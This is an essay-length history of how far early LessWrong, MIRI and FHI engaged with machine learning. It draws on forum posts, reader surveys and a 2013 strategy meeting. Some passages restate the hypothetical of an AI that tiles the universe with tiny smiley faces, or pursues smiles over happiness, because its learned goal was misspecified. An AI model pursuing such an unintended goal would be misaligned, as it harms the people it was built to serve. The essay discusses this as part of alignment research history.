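"Logical or Connectionist AI?" (2008) developed the complaint. Connectionism is an older name for the neural network approach. Strangers who heard that Yudkowsky worked on AI would ask whether he built neural networks or expert systems, which are programs made of hand-written rules. He thought the question showed how well supporters of neural networks had marketed them as the alternative to logic, when they were one technique among many. He went through the history of neural networks, from the single-layer networks of the 1950s to backpropagation, the procedure that lets a many-layered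 network adjust its weights. The post has 46 points and 26 comments. Its more popular companion, "Selling Nonapples", has 76 points and 78 comments. In it, Yudkowsky argued that rejecting a failed method is not the same as having a design for a better one.

He was right that "not logic" isn't a design, and that a method's popularity among outsiders is no evidence for it. But neither point shows that neural networks would fail, and today's leading systems are neural networks. He also argued from decades of disappointment, but the computers and datasets of those decades were tiny, a weakness in the argument that was easier to see later.

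"The Weighted Majority Algorithm" is the most technical of the seven posts. It is about ML theory, so it counts as direct ML content even under a strict reading. The algorithm can, for example, predict each day whether it will rain, using advice from *n* experts. It starts by giving each expert a weight of 1. Each day, it adds up the weights of the experts on each side and predicts the outcome with the larger total. It then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

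Whenever the program makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side. Halving that part reduces the total by at least a quarter. Meanwhile, if the best expert has made *m* mistakes, that expert still has a weight of 2⁻ᵐ, and the total cannot be lower than that. So after *M* mistakes by the program,

2⁻ᵐ ≤ *n* × (3/4)ᴹ

and therefore

*M* ≤ 2.41 × (*m* + log₂ *n*)

With 16 experts, the best of whom is wrong 10 times, the program makes at most 33 mistakes, whatever the weather. A randomised version follows one expert at a time, chosen at random with a probability that depends on the weights, and makes at most about 19 mistakes on average.

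Many researchers concluded that randomness can make a learning algorithm better. Yudkowsky thought they had misunderstood the guarantees, which cover the worst case, as if the weather were chosen by an opponent who knows the program and wants it to fail. Random choices help because this opponent can't predict them, but they add no knowledge about rain. In "Worse Than Random", published the day before, he argued that anyone who knows enough to see that randomness would improve an algorithm can use the same knowledge to find a better improvement without it. The two posts drew 198 comments between them, far more than the two about logic and neural networks.

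"Magical Categories" (2008), with 142 comments, is closest to the later work on AI risk. Hibbard had proposed training a machine to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building what it learned into a superintelligence as its values. Yudkowsky objected that tiny molecular smiley faces might fit the training examples just as well as happy people, and that a superintelligence could fill the universe with them. Soares made much the same argument about smiling puppets in 2015. The argument applies to any system that learns from examples, including those people were building in 2008, so Yudkowsky identified a problem that neural networks share even though he was sceptical of them.

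Yudkowsky seems to have written less about machine learning after LessWrong opened. The list by riceissa, which leaves out the Sequences, has 79 of his posts from 2010 to 2013 and none from 2014 or 2015. No title mentions machine learning or neural networks, and only around six are clearly about AI. Many of the others are about logic, causation, decision puzzles and running the site.

### Steinhardt on statistics

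Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning, challenged the forum's enthusiasm for Bayesian methods in "Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists" (2012) and "A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics" (2014). Bayesian methods need a starting probability for each hypothesis. Frequentists don't need one, and they judge a method by how well it performs over many possible data sets, often including the worst case. Yudkowsky had taken the Bayesian side in "Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective" (2009).

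The weighted majority algorithm has the kind of guarantee that appealed to Steinhardt, one that holds without any assumption about the weather. In the 2014 post, he used learning algorithms with such guarantees to argue that Bayesian methods are not always best. A Bayesian with accurate starting probabilities will do very well, but in many real problems nobody knows what those probabilities should be, or the exact calculation takes too long.

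Both posts draw on machine learning theory but lack the ML tag, so the count of nine omits at least two relevant posts. The 2014 post is also absent from that year's top 50, where the lowest score is 75. The dispute mattered to AI risk because MIRI's theories of ideal reasoning were largely Bayesian. If the best practical learners did not reason that way, results about an ideal Bayesian agent might not apply to them.

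### Cannell on the brain

Cannell's "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine" (June 2015) received 171 comments, almost half of the total for the nine posts. Cannell argued that the brain is mostly a single general-purpose learning system, rather than a collection of specialised parts that evolved for particular tasks. In his view, evolution supplied the overall layout, the learning rules and some basic drives, and the brain learns most of the rest from experience. Some of his evidence came from cases in which a brain region that normally handles one sense had learned to handle another.

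The conclusion for AI was that deep learning resembled how human intelligence works. If so, researchers might reach human-level AI by building larger networks with better learning rules, without first finding a mathematical theory of intelligence.

In a comment on *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, a long-standing member explained why this question divided people. The commenter recalled that when Yudkowsky was writing the Sequences in 2007 and 2008, AI researchers could see the brain's methods as efficient and understandable, and so worth learning from, or as inefficient and impossible to untangle. On the second view, they had little to learn from neuroscience and were better off using formal mathematics. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky had come to this view by reading a lot of evolutionary psychology, which emphasises specialised mental parts and could easily lead someone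 to that conclusion.

This is one person's reconstruction, written after deep learning had succeeded, but it identifies a testable premise. The decision to set neural networks aside depended partly on a belief about the brain, which Cannell disputed directly. The commenter thought the Sequences' assumptions about the brain "have not aged well", but credited the Sequences with teaching readers to change their minds in response to evidence.

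The essay's score also suggests that the forum's readers were willing to read about machine learning. Some votes may have come later, but 171 comments is a strong response on a site that was losing visitors. The shortage of machine learning posts before 2015 may have had more to do with who was writing and what they knew than with hostility from readers.

### How the forum changed

In 2021 none of LessWrong's main tags, including AI, covered more than 30 per cent of posts. The number of AI posts increased sharply from April 2022, while the numbers for most other subjects stayed constant. The front page was soon almost entirely about AI. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* attributes the change to several events. Yudkowsky published two posts that were very pessimistic about humanity's chances, and Google and OpenAI presented PaLM, a language model, and DALL-E 2, an image generator.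 New programmes were also training people to work on AI safety, and their participants wrote on the forum.

The 2022 archive on LessWrong shows how large the difference is. The table gives ranges for AI and ML because a few posts are borderline.

| Year | Top posts listed | About AI or its institutions | Direct ML content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| 2014 | 50 | 4–7 (8–14%) | 0 |
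| 2022 | 50 | 30–32 (60–64%) | 6–8 (12–16%) |

None of the top posts of 2010 or 2014 resemble the ML posts of 2022, which include a study of how a small network suddenly learns to generalise, an analysis of how much training data language models need and a test of what DALL-E 2 could draw.

The site's staff worried that so many AI posts would drive away people with other interests. They commissioned posts on rationality and planned to give AI posts less prominence by default. One non-technical reader had hidden the AI tag because the subject caused them severe anxiety, and was close to leaving the site.

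In 2010 only about one in 50 popular LessWrong posts was about AI, and members were much more likely to read about procrastination. By August 2026 the forum had more than three times as many posts under AI as under rationality, so someone who joined after 2022 could easily assume that it was always mainly about AI. They might then wrongly take nine posts on machine learning as proof that thousands of posts about AI didn't cover it.

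## Occupation and training in the LessWrong surveys

LessWrong may have published little about machine learning because few of its members worked on it. Members surveyed the site's readers six times between 2009 and 2016, and the published results of five surveys include professions. In those five, between 2.8 and 3.9 per cent of respondents said they worked in AI, with no clear rise as deep learning became popular.

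### How the surveys worked

Scott Alexander ran the first five surveys. Each time he posted a questionnaire on LessWrong, left it open for a few weeks and published the totals. A member called ingres ran the sixth in the spring of 2016.

| Survey | Responses | Days open |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 33 |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 23 |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 40 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 27 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 39 |

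The extra days in 2013 explain only a little of that year's growth, because 1,506 people had answered within the first 23 days. The doubling in 2016 is harder to interpret, because ingres designed that survey to also reach the many members who had moved to other blogs and sites. Nobody ran a survey in 2015, the year when machine learning became more visible in the output of LessWrong, MIRI and FHI.

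Anyone who saw the questionnaire could answer it, so the respondents were volunteers, not a random sample. In 2012 Alexander was surprised that several people close to the community hadn't heard of the survey until he mentioned it. Another member had counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments, but only about 600 respondents that year had ever commented or posted. The survey therefore reached at most 43 per cent of those who had commented regularly, though some of the others had probably left the site.

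### Professions from 2011 to 2016

The questionnaire divided computing into AI, other academic computing and practical computing, which covers most programmers. The 2014 figures below come from Alexander's *2014 Survey Results* (2015). Some published percentages do not match the published counts, so the table uses the counts.

| Profession | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
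| AI | 43 (3.9%) | 39 (3.3%) | 47 (2.9%) | 42 (2.8%) | 79 (3.5%) |
| Other academic computing | 366 (33.6%), with practical | 72 (6.1%) | 107 (6.5%) | 106 (7.1%) | 156 (7.0%) |
| Practical computing | – | 344 (29.0%) | 505 (30.9%) | 477 (31.7%) | 681 (30.5%) |
| Mathematics | 15 (1.4%) | 109 (9.2%) | 139 (8.5%) | 121 (8.1%) | 147 (6.6%) |
| Statistics | 14 (1.3%) | – | 23 (1.4%) | – | – |
| Engineering | – | 98 (8.3%) | 128 (7.8%) | 104 (6.9%) | 150 (6.7%) |
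| Philosophy | 39 (3.6%) | 36 (3.0%) | 41 (2.5%) | 36 (2.4%) | 54 (2.4%) |
| People in the total | 1,090 | 1,185 | 1,636 | 1,503 | 2,234 |

Alexander's 2009 results do not include professions. The 2012 total is ten less than the number of responses, and the 2016 total covers only people who answered the question.

The share of respondents working in AI fell by just over 1 percentage point between 2011 and 2014, despite the deep learning breakthrough of 2012. Random samples of these sizes could easily differ by up to 1.4 points by chance, so the fall is too small to mean much. The number of AI workers stayed between 39 and 47 throughout, even as total responses rose and fell by hundreds.

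The rise to 3.5 per cent in 2016 could also be due to chance, and it depends on the denominator. That figure excludes roughly 850 people who skipped the question about their profession or gave up before reaching it. The 79 AI workers are only 2.6 per cent of all 3,083 respondents. The 2016 survey also covered a wider group of people, so even a larger change might have come from the difference in who was surveyed.

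In the 2022 survey, 32 of about 178 respondents who gave a profession worked in AI. That share, 18 per cent, is five times the 2016 share. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, but the difference is far too large to be chance. AI also came to dominate the forum's front page that year. Nothing comparable happened between 2011 and early 2016.

The other rows are less reliable than they look. The number of mathematicians rose from 15 to 109 in one year, which is implausible because the number of respondents grew by only a tenth. Most of the mathematicians in 2011 were probably counted in that year's large "hard sciences" group.

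Three of the five lists omit statistics, which affects the machine learning count because many statisticians use machine learning. The professions published for 2016 add up to 62 fewer people than the total. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*, which used the same data, lists statistics as a profession, so most of the missing 62 were probably statisticians. If so, there were nearly as many statisticians as AI workers.

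### How precise is 2.8 per cent?

The usual way to express the uncertainty in a survey percentage is a 95 per cent interval. For a share *p* among *n* people, it runs from

*p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) to *p* + 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

In 2014, *p* was 42/1,503, or 0.028. The standard error is 0.0043 and the margin of error is 0.0083, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 2.0 to 3.6 per cent. If Alexander had drawn many random samples of 1,503 readers and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would have contained the true share.

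The interval understates the uncertainty because the respondents were volunteers. If AI workers were half as likely as other readers to complete the long questionnaire, their true share would be about 5.4 per cent. If they were twice as likely, perhaps because the site's subject was close to their work, it would be about 1.4 per cent. Both figures are outside the interval, and more volunteers would not have corrected the error.

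The survey also does not show how many of the 42 worked on machine learning. In 2014 "AI" could still mean logic, planning or robotics, and a MIRI researcher who wrote only proofs could reasonably have chosen it. Some of the 42 were probably students who were not yet working. Students made up 37 per cent of respondents, and the number of respondents who gave a profession means that at least 490 of the 553 students must have given one, presumably the field they were studying or hoped to enter. If the AI group had the same share of students, about 15 of the 42 were students.

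The count also misses some people who used machine learning. A programmer who built recommendation systems would probably have chosen practical computing, and a doctoral student in machine learning might have chosen other academic computing. If a tenth of the practical group and a quarter of the academic group used machine learning at work, they and everyone in the AI group would total about 116 people, or 8 per cent of respondents. If only half the AI group worked on machine learning and nobody else did, the share would be 1.4 per cent. These proportions are guesses, but they show that the wording of the question affects the estimate more than sampling error does.

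Even if 8 per cent of the site's readers used machine learning, they would have been a small minority, though a much larger share than in the general population. If 2.8 per cent of workers were in AI, a country with 150 million workers would have had more than four million people in the field, and no country had that many in 2014. The AI group also outnumbered the philosophers in every survey with figures for both. LessWrong attracted people from AI, as one would expect of a site founded partly to recruit researchers, but it attracted about eleven times as many practical programmers.

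Concern about AI was much more common than work on it. Alexander also asked which catastrophe was most likely to wipe out more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100. In 2014, 244 people (16 per cent) chose unfriendly AI, second only to an engineered pandemic. Even if every AI worker in the survey was among them, the other 202 had some other profession, so most of those who chose AI were judging the field from outside. This fits the critics' picture of the community, although someone can follow a field closely without working in it.

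### Degrees and training

Respondents were well educated but young. Half of those who gave their age in 2014 were 26 or under. About 7 per cent had a doctorate and another 18.5 per cent had a master's degree as their highest qualification. The figures for 2011 to 2016 are similar, with doctorates between 5.5 and 7 per cent. Alexander did not publish the subjects of the degrees, so the published results don't show how many doctorates were in machine learning.

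The results for 2012 to 2014 include no question about whether respondents had taken a machine learning course or trained a model, although the questionnaires were long and tested other kinds of knowledge. In 2012 Alexander asked whether people could do calculations with the Schrödinger equation, and 175 said they could. He wanted to know whether they were more likely to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended at length, but they were not measurably more likely to do so. He also asked every year how much of the Sequences people had read, and in 2014, 28 per cent had read all or almost all of them.

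The choice of questions is weak evidence of what the community thought worth knowing, because most questions came from earlier surveys or members' suggestions, and Alexander was trying to describe the readership in general. The questions do not directly measure how many readers knew machine learning, and profession is a poor substitute because over a third of respondents were still students.

### Readers and writers

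Most respondents contributed little or nothing to what LessWrong published. In the 2014 survey, 528 of them (35.1 per cent) read the site without an account, and another 221 (14.7 per cent) had registered but never written anything. The median respondent spent five minutes a day on the site.

| Use of the site in 2014 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read without an account | 528 | 35.1% |
| Had an account but never wrote | 221 | 14.7% |
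| Had only commented | 419 | 27.9% |
| Had posted in Discussion | 207 | 13.8% |
| Had posted in Main | 102 | 6.8% |

Main was the section for more polished essays, and its authors had the most influence on what the site was known for. Survey respondents included 102 of these authors in 2012, 103 in 2013 and 102 in 2014. The readership grew by several hundred over the same period, so the average respondent became slightly less representative of Main's authors.

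If 2.8 per cent of the Main authors worked in AI, there were only about three of them. But active members differed from the rest in other ways. *LessWrong and cryonics* reports that in the 2012 data about a sixth of the site's veterans had signed up for cryonics, compared with none of the newcomers, yet the veterans thought the procedure less likely to work. Across all respondents that year, fewer than 4 per cent had signed up. Fear of AI was also more common among active members. Of 24 members who claimed at least 4,000 karma (the points that other users award for posts and comments), ten (42 per cent) chose unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe, compared with 13.5 per cent of all respondents.

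AI workers may also have been more common among the Main authors than among all respondents. If they were four times as common, there would have been 11 of them instead of three. They might equally have been rarer, since professional researchers have other places to publish. A survey also gives a prolific author such as Steinhardt the same weight as someone who had never registered.

Alexander published 1,430 responses to the 2014 survey as a spreadsheet, leaving out the 73 people who had asked for privacy. Each row lists a person's profession, use of the site and karma, so anyone could count how many of the respondents who listed AI as their profession had posted in Main. No published analysis appears to include this count.

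Several analyses come close to comparing profession with posting. One member compared 107 people who had at least 1,000 karma in 2012 with all respondents on age, income, test scores, relationships and other subjects, but not profession. Commenters on *2014 Survey Results* analysed how well people judged their own knowledge. On ten trivia questions, respondents expected to get 0.39 more right than they did, while those with at least 1,000 karma overestimated by 0.14. The Brain Preservation Foundation used profession, but compared it with attitudes to cryonics instead of posting. It found that people who worked with computers were more interested in cryonics than biologists, neuroscientists and statisticians were.

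Even the right comparison would leave a lot of doubt. If three of the 102 Main authors turned out to work in AI, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.6 to 8.4 per cent. That range is too wide to tell whether AI workers were rarer among the authors than among the readers, or up to three times as common.

The spreadsheet also leaves out some of the people who matter most. Well-known members had more reason than lurkers to ask for privacy, because a karma score and a profession could identify them. Others never took the survey. When figures for members with over 4,000 karma appeared, one reader noticed that none of them shared the reader's personality type, and joked that this revealed that the reader hadn't filled in the survey.

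## Whether people who knew machine learning were central

Defenders of the early writers say that a few well-placed people who knew machine learning steered everyone else, which a survey of readers can't confirm or rule out. They most often name Paul Christiano, Jessica Taylor, Daniel Dewey, Owain Evans, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei, Shane Legg, Nick Hay and Jacob Cannell. Several are now famous, and Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Their fame makes the list look more impressive than it would have in 2013, so the fair test is their standing by the end of 2015.

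### Four tests

A central figure does much of the research, writes a notable part of the output or decides what others work on. To distinguish such people from advisers, visitors and commenters, it helps to ask whether they held a paid research post at MIRI or FHI before 2016 and how many works they had on the two institutes' publication lists by then. It is also useful to ask whether they helped to set the agenda, for example by writing a research plan or leading a project, and whether colleagues took up their ideas at the time.

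| Person | Training by 2015 | Paid research post | Works on the lists | Part in the agenda | Influence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dewey | Computer science | FHI, from 2012 | At least 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Mathematics, then computer science | None known; MIRI research associate | About 5 | Some | Yes |
| Taylor | Computer science | MIRI, from August 2015 | 2 | Not until 2016 | Little |
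| Evans | Philosophy, with computer models of inference | FHI, by 2015 | 1 | No | Little |
| Steinhardt | Computer science | None | 0 | Only as a critic | Probably some |
| Amodei | Biophysics | None | 0 | Only as a critic | Little |
| Legg | Theory of AI | None | 0 | No | Indirect |
| Hay | Computer science | None known | 0 | No | Little known |
| Cannell | Unclear | None | 0 | No | On forum readers |

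The count excludes three works that Evans wrote before joining FHI. Christiano and Taylor wrote one paper together, so the nine people produced about nine different works, or 9 per cent of the 105 works on AI that MIRI and FHI published. Only four of the nine are about learning, by real or ideal systems. The other five are all theory and have Christiano as an author.

Steinhardt, Amodei, Legg, Hay and Cannell have nothing on either list. MIRI hired two researchers in 2014 and four in 2015, according to MIRI (2016), and none of the five was among them. They could still have had influence, since influence often happens in conversation and leaves no record. A "no" in the column for positions is therefore more certain than a "little" in the last column. Cannell could hardly have met the criteria for positions and publications, because he wrote for a forum that had no research staff.

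### Degrees and papers

Dewey is the only one of the nine who clearly passes every test. He had studied computer science and was one of two people FHI hired to work on technical AI safety. Bostrom drew on Dewey's 2011 proposal for agents that learn their values, and in 2015 Dewey wrote the Future of Life Institute's research priorities with Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. His career is good evidence that someone with a technical education could be central at FHI, but because most of his own work was about idealised agents, it is weaker evidence that FHI was interested in how existing learning systems behaved.

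FHI's other technical hire, Armstrong, had a doctorate in mathematics, yet wrote the paper most clearly about machine learning on either institute's list. Evans, who took his doctorate in a department of linguistics and philosophy, was first author on FHI's other clear machine learning paper. Identifying FHI's machine learning researchers by their degrees would pick out Dewey and miss Armstrong and Evans. At MIRI, the same method would pick out Christiano and Taylor, who had trained in computer science but whose papers up to 2015 were about logic, game theory and ideal reasoners.

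Training and output need separate counts. The name of someone's department is also a poor guide to what they know. Evans, for example, learned some of the relevant methods by using computer models of inference in his thesis, regardless of his degree field.

Job titles can also mislead. Ben Goertzel, who builds AI systems, became MIRI's director of research in September 2007, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. This was the institute's most senior research title, but his practical experience made almost no difference to what MIRI published. Until 2010 his work there centred on OpenCog, a project to build a general AI, and the only article on learning in MIRI's list from those years is about an ideal agent that nobody could build.

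Sandberg includes a photograph of Evans at an FHI seminar in May 2012, with Bostrom, Drexler and the physicist David Deutsch. The seminar took place three years before Evans's first machine learning paper at FHI, but the photograph doesn't prove that he belonged to the institute then. He didn't finish his thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until 2015, and he could have attended the seminar without being employed by FHI.

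### The meeting of October 2013

The best record of how MIRI dealt with people who knew machine learning is of a long argument about strategy on 27 October 2013. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser represented MIRI. Their visitors were Steinhardt, Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to the summary MIRI (2014) published in January, Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford and Amodei was a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics there. Amodei is now the best-known machine learning figure of the five, but at the time he worked in another field.

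In about 2015, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, described Steinhardt and Amodei as its scientific advisers. By then Amodei was a research scientist at the Silicon Valley AI laboratory of the Chinese internet company Baidu. MIRI's account from January 2014 describes them only as members of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They may have been advising Karnofsky informally at the time of the meeting.

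People who knew machine learning certainly took part as critics. In *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, an edited transcript from Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky said he had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt often talked about MIRI's decisions and thought, "That's a bad strategy." Steinhardt drafted the summary afterwards, and Yudkowsky rewrote his own side. The summary lists 12 disagreements, all with Yudkowsky on one side. Steinhardt is on the other side in nine and Amodei in six.

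The main technical dispute was about what kind of evidence could show that an AI was safe. Steinhardt thought statistical methods could be very robust, and that logical ones were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only for the conditions it covered. If 1,000 independent trials under the same conditions had all succeeded, he said, he would put the chance of failure on the next such trial below 1 in 1,000.

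A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the same answer. For someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance of a failure after *n* successes in a row is

1/(*n* + 2)

which is 1 in 1,002 when *n* is 1,000. The formula only works if the next trial comes from the same barrel. Yudkowsky thought that an AI's situation would change so much when it became superintelligent that its earlier record would say little about what it did next.

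Yudkowsky used a version of the smiley-face example from his 2008 post, in which an AI makes people happy only until it finds a more direct way to produce smiles. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. Steinhardt argued that the world changes all the time, so a system that coped so badly with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, and that the mistake would be made by its programmers, who had misread its goal. This is a good reply, because a system can have an excellent model of the world and still pursue a goal that nobody intended.

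As a more practical example, Amodei asked Yudkowsky to suppose that within 10 or 20 years Google builds a general vision system by statistical learning, and that nobody can follow its inner workings in detail. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put it inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to, if people understood the learning algorithm and the system only formed beliefs about what it saw. He worried about learned components that choose actions, above all actions that change the AI itself. Muehlhauser went further and said that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". As in the 2014 agenda, MIRI doubted whether machine learning would be safe, not whether it would work.

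Knowing machine learning did not guarantee better forecasts either. Steinhardt and Amodei thought an AI that simply answers questions was fairly feasible, while Yudkowsky thought it would be really hard to build. Judging by today's chatbots, Steinhardt and Amodei were broadly right. But they also expected that examining such a system's internal state would not be too hard. Yudkowsky expected AI systems to be opaque at first, which has turned out to be closer to the truth.

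The exchange most helpful to the critics was about how to give an AI the right goals. Steinhardt mentioned programs that infer an expert driver's goals from how they drive. For example, if a driver regularly takes a smooth 12-minute road instead of a bumpy 10-minute one, the program can infer that the driver would give up at least two minutes to avoid the bumps. This technique is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Ng and Russell had described it in 2000. Yudkowsky replied, "I have not heard of that as a reinforcement learning paradigm."

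He quickly noticed its main limitation, that people had already sorted the roads into smooth, bumpy and slippery. A program that came up with the idea of slipperiness itself would have impressed him much more. He may also have known the technique under another name, and MIRI edited and paraphrased parts of the transcript. Still, inferring goals from behaviour was close to the centre of his own research problem, and he seems to have heard about a 13-year-old line of work on it from a graduate student.

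When Yudkowsky complained that newcomers had naive ideas about Friendly AI, Steinhardt said that judging them on this was as unfair as judging Yudkowsky by how well he could implement a machine learning algorithm, because "Eliezer hasn't spent any time developing that skill". Steinhardt was defending the newcomers, and this is only one acquaintance's opinion. But it suggests that a friendly critic who knew the field did not regard MIRI's senior researcher as a machine learning practitioner.

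Towards the end, Karnofsky urged MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt, "the people he knows and people who actually work on AI related stuff". This puzzled Muehlhauser, since he saw much of his daily work as engaging academics, and Yudkowsky had just lectured at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Steinhardt thought the real disagreement was about mathematicians versus others. Karnofsky would have had little reason to give this advice if people from Steinhardt's field had already been central at MIRI.

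### What the advice changed

Steinhardt met Muehlhauser again on 21 January 2014, and they discussed research directions among other topics (MIRI 2014). In MIRI's paraphrase, Steinhardt said that differences in culture and communication were probably a bigger obstacle with other researchers than the length of MIRI's arguments. He would have started with the harm that badly engineered systems do and the growing use of autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along those lines, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people had not been excited about the framing.

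The next research hires did not fit Karnofsky's advice. In March 2014 MIRI (2014) announced that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares had joined. Fallenstein had attended four of MIRI's workshops and contributed to several results in Friendly AI theory. Soares had worked through much of MIRI's course list before attending a workshop in December 2013. Both had come in through the mathematical programme, less than five months after the meeting. MIRI may already have been close to hiring them, so the hires reflect how quickly the advice could take effect as well as whether anyone accepted it.

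The case for influence on the content of the research is stronger. Yudkowsky apparently hadn't heard of inverse reinforcement learning before October 2013. MIRI's agenda cited Ng and Russell's paper on it in December 2014, and Soares discussed the technique in his paper on learning values in January 2015. Steinhardt had also told MIRI that he was much more excited about how an AI could acquire the right goals than about the logical obstacles to self-trust. These dates are consistent with Steinhardt having helped to introduce the subject, but Soares could have found it in a textbook, and MIRI was in touch with Russell himself.

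If the advisers did have an effect, it was limited, since much of their disagreement with MIRI remained after three years of conversation. In October 2016 a MIRI employee wrote that Open Philanthropy's research advisers still did not think that logical uncertainty, decision theory or Vingean reflection was likely to matter for safety. Those were three of the six topics in MIRI's 2014 agenda.

### Christiano's two reputations

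Christiano is the hardest person to classify, because he is now known for work on machine learning but was then known at MIRI for work on logic. Filan (2021) says he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then ran the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models. Learning theory is the mathematics of what a program can learn from limited data. MATS's *Paul Christiano* also gives his subject as statistical learning theory.

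Anyone who describes Paul Christiano as MIRI's machine learning expert in 2013 is probably reading his later career back into the past. *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Ford, 2014) called him a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley with a mathematics degree and a fascination with the design of algorithms. In May 2015 he belonged to Berkeley's Theory of Computing Group, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015). He may well have known a good deal of learning theory by then, since he would already have been some way into his doctorate.

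Christiano's position at MIRI is also unclear. MIRI called him a "UC Berkeley student and MIRI research associate" when it announced one of his reports. When Soares listed the ways MIRI measured its success in 2015, he counted research associates separately from the research team, so an associate was probably not an ordinary member of staff. The database AI Watch links Christiano to nine organisations, including MIRI and FHI, but it lacks start dates for more than 1,200 of the positions it records, so a reader could easily mistake a link from 2018 for one from 2013.

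Even so, Christiano was not marginal. When Karnofsky asked in October 2013 what Christiano was doing, Muehlhauser said he was developing a theory of probability for mathematical statements, which had come out of a MIRI workshop in November 2012. Christiano had just presented it at Harvard. Yudkowsky called the theory "extremely representative" of the ideas that might get around one of MIRI's main logical obstacles. Steinhardt, who was arguing for a different kind of research, proposed asking how an AI with unlimited computing power could acquire a goal it did not yet know, a question he had also heard from Christiano.

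Both sides of the argument were therefore using his ideas. In August 2014 he also helped Katja Grace launch AI Impacts, a project on when and how advanced AI might arrive. He wrote or co-wrote about five of MIRI's 61 articles from 2012 to 2015, or 8 per cent, which is a lot for someone who was also a student elsewhere. He was a central figure, though not an employee. But his work for MIRI before 2016 was mostly mathematics about ideal reasoning, so counting him as central does little to raise the machine learning share of its output.

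### One hire in a team of three

Percentages of staff can mean little for a team as small as MIRI's. On 11 June 2015 Soares said that MIRI had three people on its research team and that a fourth, Taylor, would join in August. If Taylor had trained in machine learning or a closely related field and none of the other three had, the share rose from zero to 25 per cent when Taylor joined. If one of the three had too, it rose from 33 to 50 per cent. A critic who counted in July and a defender who counted in September could therefore reach very different figures and both be correct.

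Counting months of research gives a steadier figure than counting people. If Yudkowsky did research throughout 2014 and 2015, he contributed 24 months. Fallenstein contributed 22 months from March 2014, and Soares 15 before he became director in June 2015. Taylor worked the last five months of 2015, which is 5 of the 66 months in total, or just under 8 per cent. Including the other three researchers who joined in 2015 would lower her share further. She could have had a large effect on MIRI's plans for 2016, but not on most of what it had produced by the end of 2015.

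Taylor had a large effect on MIRI's plans. By October 2016 she was leading its new programme on machine learning. Soares presented this as a natural result of hiring people with their own views, not as a change of strategy. In July 2017, MIRI cut the programme back because Taylor and another key researcher, Patrick LaVictoire, had left and a third was on leave. Because so few people were involved, the share of staff in machine learning reflects their individual careers more than the institute's beliefs.

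### Legg, Hay and Cannell

By 2013 nobody on the list was closer to the forefront of machine learning than Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind in 2010. His doctorate under Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, also prepared him to understand MIRI's work. But DeepMind was a separate company, and Legg had no research post at MIRI or FHI. If he influenced their papers, it was probably through the theory of ideal agents rather than DeepMind's experiments.

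LessWrong treated Legg as an outside expert. The deep learning researcher who had joined the Montreal group in 2013 later recommended the forum's interviews on AI risk to colleagues there, and recognised four of the people interviewed, including Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. Forum members were clearly curious about what such people thought, but the choice to interview them suggests they weren't already part of the forum's discussions.

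Hay's claim rests mainly on his training as a doctoral student of Stuart Russell at Berkeley. MIRI had summer interns from 2008 and visiting fellows from 2009, so he could have spent time there without appearing in its list of hires. But a visit, even a useful one, would not make him central. Not everyone in the field would have accepted the credential, either. According to the same researcher, people working on deep learning in Montreal dismissed Russell as a representative of old-fashioned AI.

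Cannell's case is almost the reverse of Hay's. His 2015 essay on the brain was popular on LessWrong, but he had no known position and his training is unclear. The large response from readers was a kind of influence, but it came in the last six months of the period, and nothing suggests that MIRI or FHI changed its plans because of it.

The Montreal researcher's memories also help explain why the list is so short. Over drinks with other members of the group, the researcher once predicted that superhuman AI would "eat the earth", and everyone reacted as if the researcher were crazy. The researcher recalled this more than a decade later, but if people who knew deep learning rarely worried about extinction, MIRI and FHI had few of them to recruit.

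### How central were they?

Dewey was central at FHI by the end of 2015, and Christiano was central to MIRI's research without being on its staff. Taylor and Evans had only recently begun to matter, and the other five were advisers or outsiders. This arguably undervalues advice. MIRI's leadership gave Steinhardt two long hearings in three months, which is more than most institute employees get. His and Amodei's opinions also mattered because they advised Open Philanthropy, a potential funder, when MIRI's annual budget was about $1 million. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 and $3.75 million over three years in 2017.

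The grants came after the period, though, and MIRI's research before them shows only a modest response to the advice. Being consulted also doesn't make someone central. In the first four months of 2014, the funder discussed the same risks with Russell and two senior machine learning researchers, Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, but one recorded conversation doesn't make Mitchell a central figure in early AI risk writing. Steinhardt and Amodei were much more involved, but they were trying to change MIRI's direction from outside.

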